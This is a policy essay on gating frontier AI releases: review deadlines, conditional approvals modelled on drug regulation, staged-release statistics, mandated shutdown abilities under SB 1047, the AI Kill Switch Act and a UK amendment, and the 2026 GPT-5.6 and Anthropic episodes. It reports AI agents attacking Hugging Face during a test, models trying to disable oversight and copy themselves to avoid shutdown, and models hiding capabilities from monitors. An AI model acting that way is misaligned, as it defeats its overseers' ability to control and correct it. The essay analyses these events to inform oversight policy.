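The queue would also grow quickly. If five developers each submitted a model every three months, the authority would have about 17 under review at any time. The public would be using models at least ten months old, while the developers' own staff worked with the next three generations. Unless the gate also covered internal use, a slow review would widen the gap between the models available to the companies and those available to everyone else, including the people who defend hospitals and power grids against hackers.

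Little of what makes drug review slow applies to AI. FDA reviewers work through thousands of pages on each drug and inspect the factories that will make it. Most tests of an AI model take days, and the authority can run many of them at once. Trials with human participants, such as the two-month virus trial, take longer, as does investigating unexpected results.

That suggests a short deadline with a narrow exception. The authority could have 30 days for an ordinary review, the same as the maximum in the 2026 executive order. It could take longer only if it named the question that was still open, the test that would answer it and the date the test would end. In the virus case, the developer would learn within 30 days that the review would take another two months, and why. Developers could shorten the wait by giving the authority access to checkpoints during training, so that it had its tests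 ready when the final model arrived.

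## Approving a release on conditions

A 30-day review will often leave a question open, such as whether the safeguards can survive weeks of attack by skilled people. The authority can then allow a limited release while the evidence comes in. This works only if the conditions are precise enough for someone to tell when the developer has broken them.

### What each condition has to specify

| Condition | What the approval has to specify | What can go wrong otherwise |
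|---|---|---|
| Named users | The company, which staff and contractors may use the model, and whether the company may build it into its own products | One approved company passes the model on to a million customers |
| Capped numbers | Whether the cap counts people, accounts or uses | A thousand accounts each run 500 agents |
| Disabled functions | The function, and a test showing that users can't get it back | Users reach the same function through another tool |
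| Expiry date | The day, and what the developer must switch off on it | The permission drifts on because nobody has decided to end it |
| Monitoring | What the developer records, what share of planted test cases it must catch, and how soon it must report | A monitor that misses most cases satisfies the condition |
| A later study | The design, size and start date, and which result counts as failure | The study starts years late, or both sides read the result their own way |

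Monitoring is probably the easiest condition to write badly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's monitors flagged about 95% of the biology cases in a deliberately difficult set of examples, but only 81% of the cybersecurity cases. A developer could meet a rule that required only "monitoring for cyber misuse" with that monitor, or with one that flagged half as many cases.

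OpenAI gave individuals with special access to its most cyber-capable models until September 1 to add hardware-backed passkeys, which make an account harder to steal. Anyone who didn't would return to ordinary access, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). The condition was well designed because the rule included the consequence, so the company didn't need to investigate anyone or make a decision when the deadline came.

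### The launch of GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked the company to release it only to partners that officials had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. On June 24, Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

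Altman told staff the next day that the government would be "approving access customer by customer," The Information reported. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected anything so strict, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. They could use the models through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex, but not through ChatGPT. OpenAI said it selected the companies by sharing names with the government and getting feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). At least one earlier tester, the head of the chatbot company T3 Chat, mentioned losing access before the public release (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). OpenAI complained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*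 (2026) that this kind of process keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer networks, among others.

CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch, which Axios reported on July 8. By then, OpenAI was expanding the preview globally, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. OpenAI released the models to the public on July 9, after a 13-day preview. A White House official denied that the government had approved anything, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

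The evidence at that point was mixed. Britain's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks (ways past the safeguards that work on many different requests) in every round of its cybersecurity testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block those jailbreaks, but according to the system card, the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. If a written condition had required the institute's testers to search for a week without finding one, for example, Sol might have stayed in preview much longer.

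Much of the episode never became public. OpenAI did not name the 20 or so companies in its announcement, and neither side explained how officials judged them or whether they turned any away. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). In the release post, OpenAI reported that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but did not say whether officials had asked for this. No one published the test result that would have extended the preview. In a letter dated August 3 (U.S. Senate, 2026), five senators asked the administration what its criteria and legal authority were and how a company could appeal.

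### Conditions without a statute

OpenAI cooperated even though the government had no law to cite. The Center for American Progress attributes this to the export controls on Anthropic, which it calls "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models." That threat must have mattered, since the Commerce Department was only just letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected partners. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cooperate. It called the preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks," and broader availability did follow within weeks.

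In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy points to another incentive. Taking part becomes a competitive advantage because the government helps choose the partners who get a model early.

The arrangement also depended on OpenAI running the models on its own computers, which let it limit access to 20 companies. The preview continued while officials had doubts, so in practice the models could not be released more widely until officials approved, as under prior approval.

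A statute would have given the arrangement an end date. Without one, OpenAI could only have waited or defied officials if they had stopped answering in July. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained to Fortune of an informal licensing regime "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries." The informality also weakened the government's position, because no public commitment obliged OpenAI to keep its new safeguards after July 9. The restrictions applied only to customers, so they didn't cover OpenAI's own agents, some of them running Sol, which began attacking Hugging Face the day after the public release.

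### Accelerated approval of drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration has approved some drugs on conditions since 1992, when it created its accelerated approval route during the AIDS epidemic. A drug for a serious disease can go on sale if it improves a substitute measure, such as tumor size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better. Patients can get a good drug years earlier this way, and HIV drugs are the usual example.

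The follow-up has been much weaker. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services counted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021. For 104 of them, the company hadn't finished its confirmatory trials, and in 35 of those cases at least one trial had passed its original completion date, by nearly 12 years in the worst case.

In a 2024 paper in *JAMA*, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, often because the drug had improved another substitute measure. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved.

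An accelerated approval has no end date, so a failed trial doesn't automatically take a drug off the market. In 2019, a large trial found that Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, didn't work. The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing the approval in October 2020. The manufacturer fought the proposal, and had a strong incentive to do so because it could keep selling the drug in the meantime. The approval ended only in April 2023.

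### Aduhelm

In March 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials of Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because an early analysis suggested they would fail. When more data came in, one trial showed a small benefit at a high dose and the other showed none. In November 2020, ten of 11 outside advisers to the FDA voted that the better trial wasn't adequate evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain.

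The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, through the accelerated route, because the drug cleared amyloid plaques from the brain. Three advisers resigned. Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year, and the FDA gave the company until 2030 to produce results from a confirmatory trial.

Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, then imposed a limit that the FDA had not. In April 2022, it restricted coverage of Aduhelm to patients in clinical trials, which eliminated most of the market. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024 for business reasons and ended the confirmatory trial early, so nobody learned whether the drug worked. The FDA never had to decide what to do if Biogen didn't produce the evidence. An AI authority shouldn't expect a buyer to spare it that decision, because no single buyer pays for most frontier AI.

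Congress gave the FDA stronger powers in December 2022. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. It must set the conditions for the trial by the date of approval, which may include enrollment targets and milestones, and companies must report progress about every six months. Failing to pursue the trial diligently is a violation, and the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval. These changes fix much of what went wrong with late trials, but if a company misses its deadline and the FDA does nothing, the drug stays on sale.

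### Europe's one-year authorization

The European Union's version, which dates from 2006, lasts one year. The company has to apply for renewal six months before it expires, with a report on the studies it still has to complete. If the company doesn't apply, the authorization lapses without officials having to prove anything.

Under Europe's expiry date, the developer has to return with evidence to keep its approval. Under an American accelerated approval, if the evidence is missing, the regulator has to start a case against a product that patients already use. The European default is better for AI models, because their developers know more and move faster than the authority.

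An expiry date isn't enough by itself. A European conditional authorization for a medicine stays valid while officials consider a renewal, and they rarely refuse. The EU granted 30 of these authorizations in the first ten years and revoked none. Eleven became ordinary authorizations, companies withdrew two for commercial reasons, and 17 were still conditional at the end of that period.

Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease in boys, got conditional authorization in 2014. Later trials failed to confirm the benefit, and the EU's expert committee recommended against renewal in September 2023. Families campaigned to keep the drug, and the European Commission asked the committee to reconsider. The Commission refused renewal in March 2025. So although an expiry date deals well with a company that brings no evidence, officials can still face an unpopular decision when the evidence is disappointing.

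An AI law could make it easier for officials to let an approval lapse. When the approval expired, the model could return to its previous, smaller group of users instead of being withdrawn altogether. The law could also limit an authority that was still reviewing the results to one short extension. Hospitals and businesses that already relied on the model would then be less likely to lose it overnight.

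### Published weights

These conditions stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can't check who gets a copy from someone else, count the users or read their conversations. People can retrain the model to restore a disabled function. The weights keep working after the approval expires, even if a later study shows the model is dangerous. Giving the weights only to selected people doesn't reliably prevent these problems, because the weights can leak, as LLaMA's did.

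A license could forbid certain uses, which would matter to a large company with lawyers. It would hardly deter a criminal.

The probation therefore has to come before publication. A developer could offer the model through its own servers for several months and publish the weights only if the results were good. But that trial would test the model together with filters and monitors that a downloader can remove, so the authority would also need results from testers who had removed the safeguards and retrained the model to be as harmful as possible.

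### A release in three stages

Suppose a developer wants to release a closed model that works as an agent on customers' computers, and the authority worries that the model will sometimes destroy files without permission. The concern is realistic because OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users had asked for more often than its predecessor did, though still rarely.

The number of users needed depends on how rare the harm is. If each user has a probability *p* of losing files during the trial, the chance that *n* users produce no case is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives

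*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If 3,000 people use the model and none of them loses files, the authority can be 95% confident that the true rate of file loss is below about one in 1,000 users. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, it needs about 30,000 users with no losses.

| Stage | Who may use the model | Cap | If no case occurs, the rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff of named organizations | 3,000 people | 1 in 1,000 |
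| 2 | People and businesses whose identity the developer has verified | 30,000 people | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | Anyone, until the places run out | 300,000 people | 1 in 100,000 |

Each stage lasts two weeks. The model has the same functions throughout, because a clean result with a function switched off reveals nothing about what happens when it is on. The approval also fixes in advance which events matter:

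- **Move to the next stage:** No user has lost files, the developer has investigated every complaint, and its monitor has caught at least 90 of 100 cases that the authority planted.
- **Hold:** One user has lost files. Nobody new may join until the developer has explained why.
- **Go back a stage:** A second user loses files, someone steals the weights, or the monitoring stops working for more than a day.
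- **Expiry:** If the authority hasn't confirmed the results four weeks after a stage began, the model goes back a stage. In stage 1, this means that outside use ends.

One case of lost files needn't end the trial. With one case among 30,000 users, the upper limit rises from 3 / *n* to about 4.7 / *n*, or one in 6,300. After the investigation, the authority could admit roughly 17,000 more people, and if none of them lost files, the limit would return to about one in 10,000. But if the developer retrains the model to fix the fault, the count should start again, since the earlier users tested a different model.

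The monitor's detection rate matters as much as the number of users. If the monitor catches only 81% of cases, as OpenAI's monitors did on the difficult cyber examples, the developer needs about 37,000 users to support a claim that would require 30,000 if the monitor caught every case.

A developer may be able to measure common harms without new users. OpenAI took old ChatGPT conversations and had Sol write a new final reply to each. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 replies per 100,000 would break its harassment policy. A live trial would need about 35,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing one such violation. But replaying conversations can't show what an agent would do to real files or what criminals would try with a new model.

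A preview for trusted partners reveals little about what criminals would do. The GPT-5.6 preview had about 20 companies. Even if no attacker got in through any of their accounts, that would only rule out a rate above roughly 14% of customers. Officials had also approved these companies, presumably because they seemed unlikely to misuse the model, so the rate among the public could be far higher. The preview was better suited to finding accidents and safeguards that blocked legitimate work, which OpenAI gave as part of its purpose.

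The same arithmetic limits how fast a release can safely grow. If *n* users produce no case and the next stage is *g* times as large, the expected number of cases there could still be as high as

*gn* × 3 / *n* = 3*g*.

A tenfold increase in users could therefore mean 30 people losing files, and going from 300,000 users to 30 million could mean 300. That may be acceptable, because people can often restore files from a backup. But even a next stage of the same size could lead to three cases, which is far too many if each case is someone growing a dangerous virus. For harms like that, the authority needs convincing evidence before stage 1.

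## Requiring the ability to shut a model down

An authority that lets an approval expire, or sends a model back to a smaller group of users, relies on the developer being able to switch the model off. This is difficult because a frontier model runs as thousands of copies, many of them on other companies' computers. No American law requires developers to have this ability. California's legislature passed such a requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A federal bill has been before the U.S. House since July 2026.

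### SB 1047

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

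Before training began, the developer needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown." It also needed a written safety protocol that described in detail when it would order one. A full shutdown meant stopping all of these:

- the training of a covered model
- any covered model that the developer controlled
- all derivatives that the developer controlled, such as copies and modified versions.

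The developer had to consider that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, for example if a power company depended on the model. The bill gave no rule for weighing that disruption against the danger of leaving the model running.

It was sensible to start the shutdown duty before training. OpenAI's agents reached the internet during training in 2026, and a switch installed just before release would not have been in place by then.

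Companies that rent out large computing clusters would also have needed a way to cut off everything a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The rule would have applied to clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second, which is fast enough to reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. This would have provided a second way to stop a model if the developer couldn't or wouldn't.

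The bill did not require developers to get the state's permission before releasing a model. It banned releases that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, but left the developer to judge that risk. The developer had 30 days after the release to send the attorney general a statement of compliance. In its analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) stressed that the bill did not create a "state-sponsored licensing regime."

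The version of the bill that the committee analyzed would have created an approval gate run by private auditors. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before each release. Amendments on July 3 replaced the certificate with a yearly audit.

### The amendments of 2024

Earlier versions would also have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office to review developers' yearly certifications and charge fees for its work. A senior executive would have had to sign each certification under penalty of perjury, so a deliberate lie could have been a crime. On August 15, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, removed the division and the perjury penalty. The amended bill gave the division's most important tasks to an existing agency and made the certification an ordinary statement to the attorney general.

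The same amendments weakened enforcement of the shutdown duty, as Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. (Calvin then worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.) The attorney general could now seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The amendments also removed full shutdown from the bill's list of orders a court could make. A court could still have ordered a shutdown under its general powers if the violation threatened irreparable injury, a bar that Calvin called "high but reachable."

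A developer that never built the switch would therefore probably have paid no penalty until something went wrong. Even then, the penalty for a first violation could not have exceeded 10% of the cost of the training compute, or $10 million for a model whose compute cost $100 million.

The bill's treatment of copies outside the developer's control changed several times. The original text defined a full shutdown in terms of computers in the possession of "a person," which could have meant anyone. In June, the California Legislature narrowed this to the developer and the cluster operator, and exempted copies that people had obtained under a standard open license. The July 3 text dropped that exemption and listed only "a covered model," without specifying whose. The final version added "controlled by a developer."

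So the August change restored a limit that was already in the June draft. The July wording probably didn't apply to downloaded copies either. The bill counted copies as derivatives and covered only derivatives the developer controlled, though a developer of open models would have needed a lawyer to work that out.

The final text also appears to contain a drafting error. It defines a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a full shutdown could have left the developer's cheaper fine-tuned versions running, unless they were combined with other software. A court might have read the definition more sensibly.

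### The dispute over open weights

Meta, which published the weights of its models, was among the critics. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told lawmakers in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses." The Assembly committee responded to such fears by saying that the open-source community could "rest easy," because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch." Senator Scott Wiener called the bill a "light touch, commonsense measure" in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by his office.

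The committee was right about the shutdown duty, at least under the final wording. But the ban on unreasonably risky releases was a bigger obstacle for a company that wanted to publish weights, because it also covered derivatives, including copies from which others had removed the safeguards. The developer could never recall those copies, so before publishing, it would have had to consider the worst that other people could reasonably be expected to do with them.

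That is a reasonable demand when a model may be dangerous, but it would still have been a real burden. "Light touch" describes the bill's effect on a company that hosts its own model much better than its effect on Meta.

### The veto and SB 53

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate approved the amended bill by 30 to 9 the next day. (Wiener's office announced 49 to 15 and 29 to 9, presumably because members can add or change votes after a roll call.) Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

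Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialized ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. These are fair criticisms of a compute threshold but weak arguments against a shutdown duty. The largest models run in many data centers at once, so stopping every copy takes planning, while a small model on a few servers is much easier to shut down.

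Wiener tried again the next year with SB 53, which is now law. According to his office, the bill kept the published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and plans for a public computing cluster. It dropped the shutdown duty, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the yearly audits and the duties on cloud companies. A developer must publish how it would respond to a critical safety incident, but the plan need not include a way to switch the model off.

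### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. Lieu argues that the June export controls on Anthropic showed the need for the bill, because officials had to improvise with a "blunt trade instrument" that gave them no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies to a company that runs such a system, or a product containing one, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Purely academic, personal and noncommercial uses are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions within 90 days and then every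 year.

A covered company would need the technical ability to do four things:

1. Stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing any more output.
2. End users' access.
3. Suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the department considers risky.
4. Shut the system down.

The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures that match the severity and urgency of the risk, but it wouldn't have to adopt them. A company might slow the model down, give it less computing power, disable one of its capabilities, or move the work that depends on it to a backup system or an older version. These measures are the bill's best idea, because a government that can only choose between a full shutdown and nothing will often do nothing. The bill gives the department 90 days to write the binding rule but 180 days to publish voluntary standards on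 how to shut a system down, so companies could have to comply before the guidance exists.

The four abilities don't include stopping a training run, which SB 1047 listed first. The bill is also vague about published weights. A company that must be able to shut down every copy of its system can't publish the weights at all. If the duty covers only the copies the company runs, no one could shut down all the downloaded ones. California's legislators spent the summer of 2024 settling this question, but the federal bill leaves it to the department.

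### What counts as an incident

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these abilities only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
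- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorized access to its weights.

The last two have no minimum level of harm. A coding agent that hid a shortcut from its monitor would qualify, but the Secretary's order would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a shutdown over something so small. The threshold for misuse is much higher. If a criminal were using a model to plan a virus and the model behaved as designed, the Secretary might have no power to act until at least ten people had died, and might still have none after that.

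Events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count as covered incidents. This exclusion is useful because developers would run fewer tough tests if a bad result could lead to a shutdown order. But a company has to report only covered incidents (within 15 days), so it could discover in a test that its model had blocked a shutdown and tell nobody. It would be better to exempt test results from shutdown orders but not from reporting.

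The exclusion also makes it harder for the bill to serve its stated purpose. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face and the export controls on Anthropic. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a "controlled environment", and government lawyers could argue that an attack on another company had left it, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". In Anthropic's case, officials were worried about what the models could do, and that worry could be justified without a covered incident. Officials in the same position would probably have to use export controls again.

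The text that Lieu's office published is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, which may explain the poor fit. Congress could fix it by letting the Secretary act on strong evidence that an incident is about to happen, as the FRONTIER Act does for imminent catastrophic risks.

### Orders, appeals and fines

Suppose the Secretary orders a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and logs, warn users and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department then checks that the company has complied, with a visit if necessary.

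The company has 48 hours, until noon on Wednesday, to petition the Secretary to reconsider. The petition does not pause the order. If the Secretary hasn't answered within five days, by the following Monday, the petition counts as denied. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it, and doesn't appear to need to petition the Secretary first.

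Letting silence count as refusal makes sense when the system may be dangerous, but it is harder to accept when the bill sets no expiry date for the order and no deadline for the court. A mistaken shutdown could last for months. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, by comparison, lapse after 45 or 90 days unless the government acts again.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. The larger fine would ruin a company that only just met the revenue threshold, since it would total $500 million after 25 days. But a company that earned $50 billion a year from its models would take in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the fine and keep most of its revenue. The more serious threat to such a company is that the attorney general could seek a court order, which executives would defy at personal risk.

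| | SB 1047, as passed | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of training compute | More than $100 million of computing power |
| Companies covered | Any developer of such a model | Those that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| When the ability must exist | Before training begins | Once the department's rule takes effect |
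| What must stop | Training, and all models and derivatives the developer controls | Inference, user access, selected accounts or the whole system |
| Who can order a shutdown | The developer, or a court if the attorney general sues | The company, or the Secretary after a covered incident |
| Cloud companies | Must be able to cut off a customer's resources | No separate duty |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days |
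| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation | $20 million a day |

In August 2026, Rep. Ted Lieu called for Congress to pass the "AI Kill Switch" bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Otherwise, the bill will lapse in early January 2027.

### Shutting down data centers in Britain

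A British proposal would target the data centers where models run. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, told the House of Commons on June 2, 2026 that Britain could not "pull the plug" if AI launched a dangerous cyberattack or took over its data centers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). Sobel had worked with a campaign group on the proposal, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. MPs from several parties, including two Conservatives, supported it.

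The full clause, in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would let the government make regulations giving a minister the power to shut down a data center or an AI system in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or human life. Unlike the American bill, the clause would not require the minister to wait for deaths or a loss of control.

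The clause has stronger checks on the minister, who would have to report to Parliament within seven days. If the government closed a site because its operator had broken the rules, the High Court could cancel the measures and order compensation.

Closing a whole data center is a crude way to stop one model, because hospitals and banks may be using the same building. The clause also allows the minister to target the AI system alone. It covers only systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so it would not cover a model that a company ran purely for its own research. It would also do nothing about a model attacking Britain from a data center in Texas.

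Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the clause among those the Commons debated on June 16. The Commons did not adopt Sobel's version. According to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net."

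The most useful part of the British clause may be its requirement for regular emergency exercises. Neither American bill explicitly requires a company to practice a shutdown. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the Kill Switch Act, argues that companies able to shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers. If he is right, most companies will build a shutdown mechanism without a law, and a law will be useful mainly for making sure the mechanism works.

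### What a shutdown test should show

In February 1983, the automatic shutdown system at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed twice in four days because badly maintained circuit breakers stuck. The second time, an operator noticed and stopped the reactor by hand within about half a minute. Investigators then discovered the earlier failure, which had gone unnoticed because an operator had used the manual control at almost the same moment.

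A test of an AI shutdown should therefore try each method separately. If the developer stops the model from its own control room while a cloud company cuts off the servers, the result doesn't show whether either method would have worked alone.

An authority should also limit how long a shutdown can take, measured until the last copy stops, because an average can hide a long delay. Suppose a model runs as 6,000 agents, with 2,000 in the developer's data center and 2,000 in each of two commercial clouds. Each agent takes six actions a minute. In a drill, the developer's own agents stop after two minutes and those in the first cloud after five. The second cloud takes 45 minutes because the only engineer with the right password is asleep. The median shutdown time is five minutes, but the agents take 624,000 actions after the order, 540,000 of them in the second cloud.

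The developer also has to find copies that it has forgotten, such as one on a researcher's server or in a customer's private cloud. To test this, inspectors could hide 30 harmless copies without telling the shutdown team. If the team found them all, the authority could be 95% confident that the team would miss fewer than about one in ten copies of that kind. To lower that limit to one in a hundred, the team would have to find all of about 300 hidden copies. Tests like these would reveal little about whether the team could find a copy that a model had made of itself and was trying to conceal. To find such copies, inspectors could look for chips that are still busy after the shutdown, because a frontier model needs many chips to run.

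Some activity can continue or resume after every copy of a model has stopped. Data-center software often restarts programs that crash, so inspectors should check again an hour later and the next day. Agents may also have written ordinary programs that run without them, or scheduled payments for the following week. A complete shutdown has to stop those programs, cancel the payments and revoke the passwords the agents were using.

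The switch should work even if the model tries to prevent the shutdown. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, whom the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu quotes in support of the bill, says that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid a shutdown. A model that behaves well in a drill may have recognized the drill. A more informative test would give skilled people every permission that the agents have and ask them to block the shutdown. If they succeed, the agents might be able to as well.

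### Who can use the switch

A switch that can stop a model used by thousands of businesses is an attractive target for hackers and angry employees. The usual protection is to require two people to operate it, but this makes a real shutdown slower. If the developer names two people and each can be reached within 15 minutes 95% of the time, both will be available only about 90% of the time. If any two of five people will do, the figure rises above 99.9%, as long as the same event is unlikely to make several of them unreachable at once.

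Government orders need similar protection, because a convincing forgery could do as much damage as a real order. Sobel's clause would require secure channels between ministers and data centers. A drill could include a forged order to test whether staff reject it.

### Customers and older versions

A shutdown is much easier to order if the customers who most need the model have a substitute. Suppose hospitals and power companies make 4% of all requests. If the developer keeps an older version loaded on 5% of its chips, and that version needs no more computing power per request, the developer can switch those customers to it within seconds while everyone else waits. Reserving these chips would be expensive, but probably much cheaper than stopping work at hundreds of hospitals.

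An older version may have the same flaw as the newer one, especially if both came from the same pretraining, and its safeguards may be weaker. The developer should test the older version for whatever went wrong with the newer one before moving anyone to it. Some customers also need a way to work without the model at all, because a shutdown order might cover both versions.

Customers also have to take part in the drills. Software that a hospital has adjusted to the newer model may misread the older model's answers, and an agent that stops halfway through moving patient records may leave them in two places. It is far better to find these problems in a drill, at a quiet time with engineers available, than in an emergency.

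Four ten-minute drills a year would interrupt service for 40 minutes, while a guarantee of 99.9% availability allows almost nine hours of interruptions a year. Developers may still object that drills disrupt paying customers. If a customer can't go without the model for even ten minutes, the authority should know that before it has to decide whether to order a shutdown. It could then require the developer to arrange a backup for that customer as a condition of keeping its approval.

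## Ordering a halt and approving the restart

A developer that can shut down its model still needs to know who may order a shutdown, on what grounds, and how to get the model running again. American law had no specific rules on these questions in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They share one underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners who defend computer networks could use it.

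Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way past Fable's safeguards and told the company. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

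Officials said they spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details. The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a license, but gave no reason for the restriction, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

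The letter covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access to both models. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable became publicly available again the next day.

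The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That makes sense, because officials could vet a hundred institutions but not the general public.

### The disputed reason

According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to other models, and all of them could do it, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what was in it.

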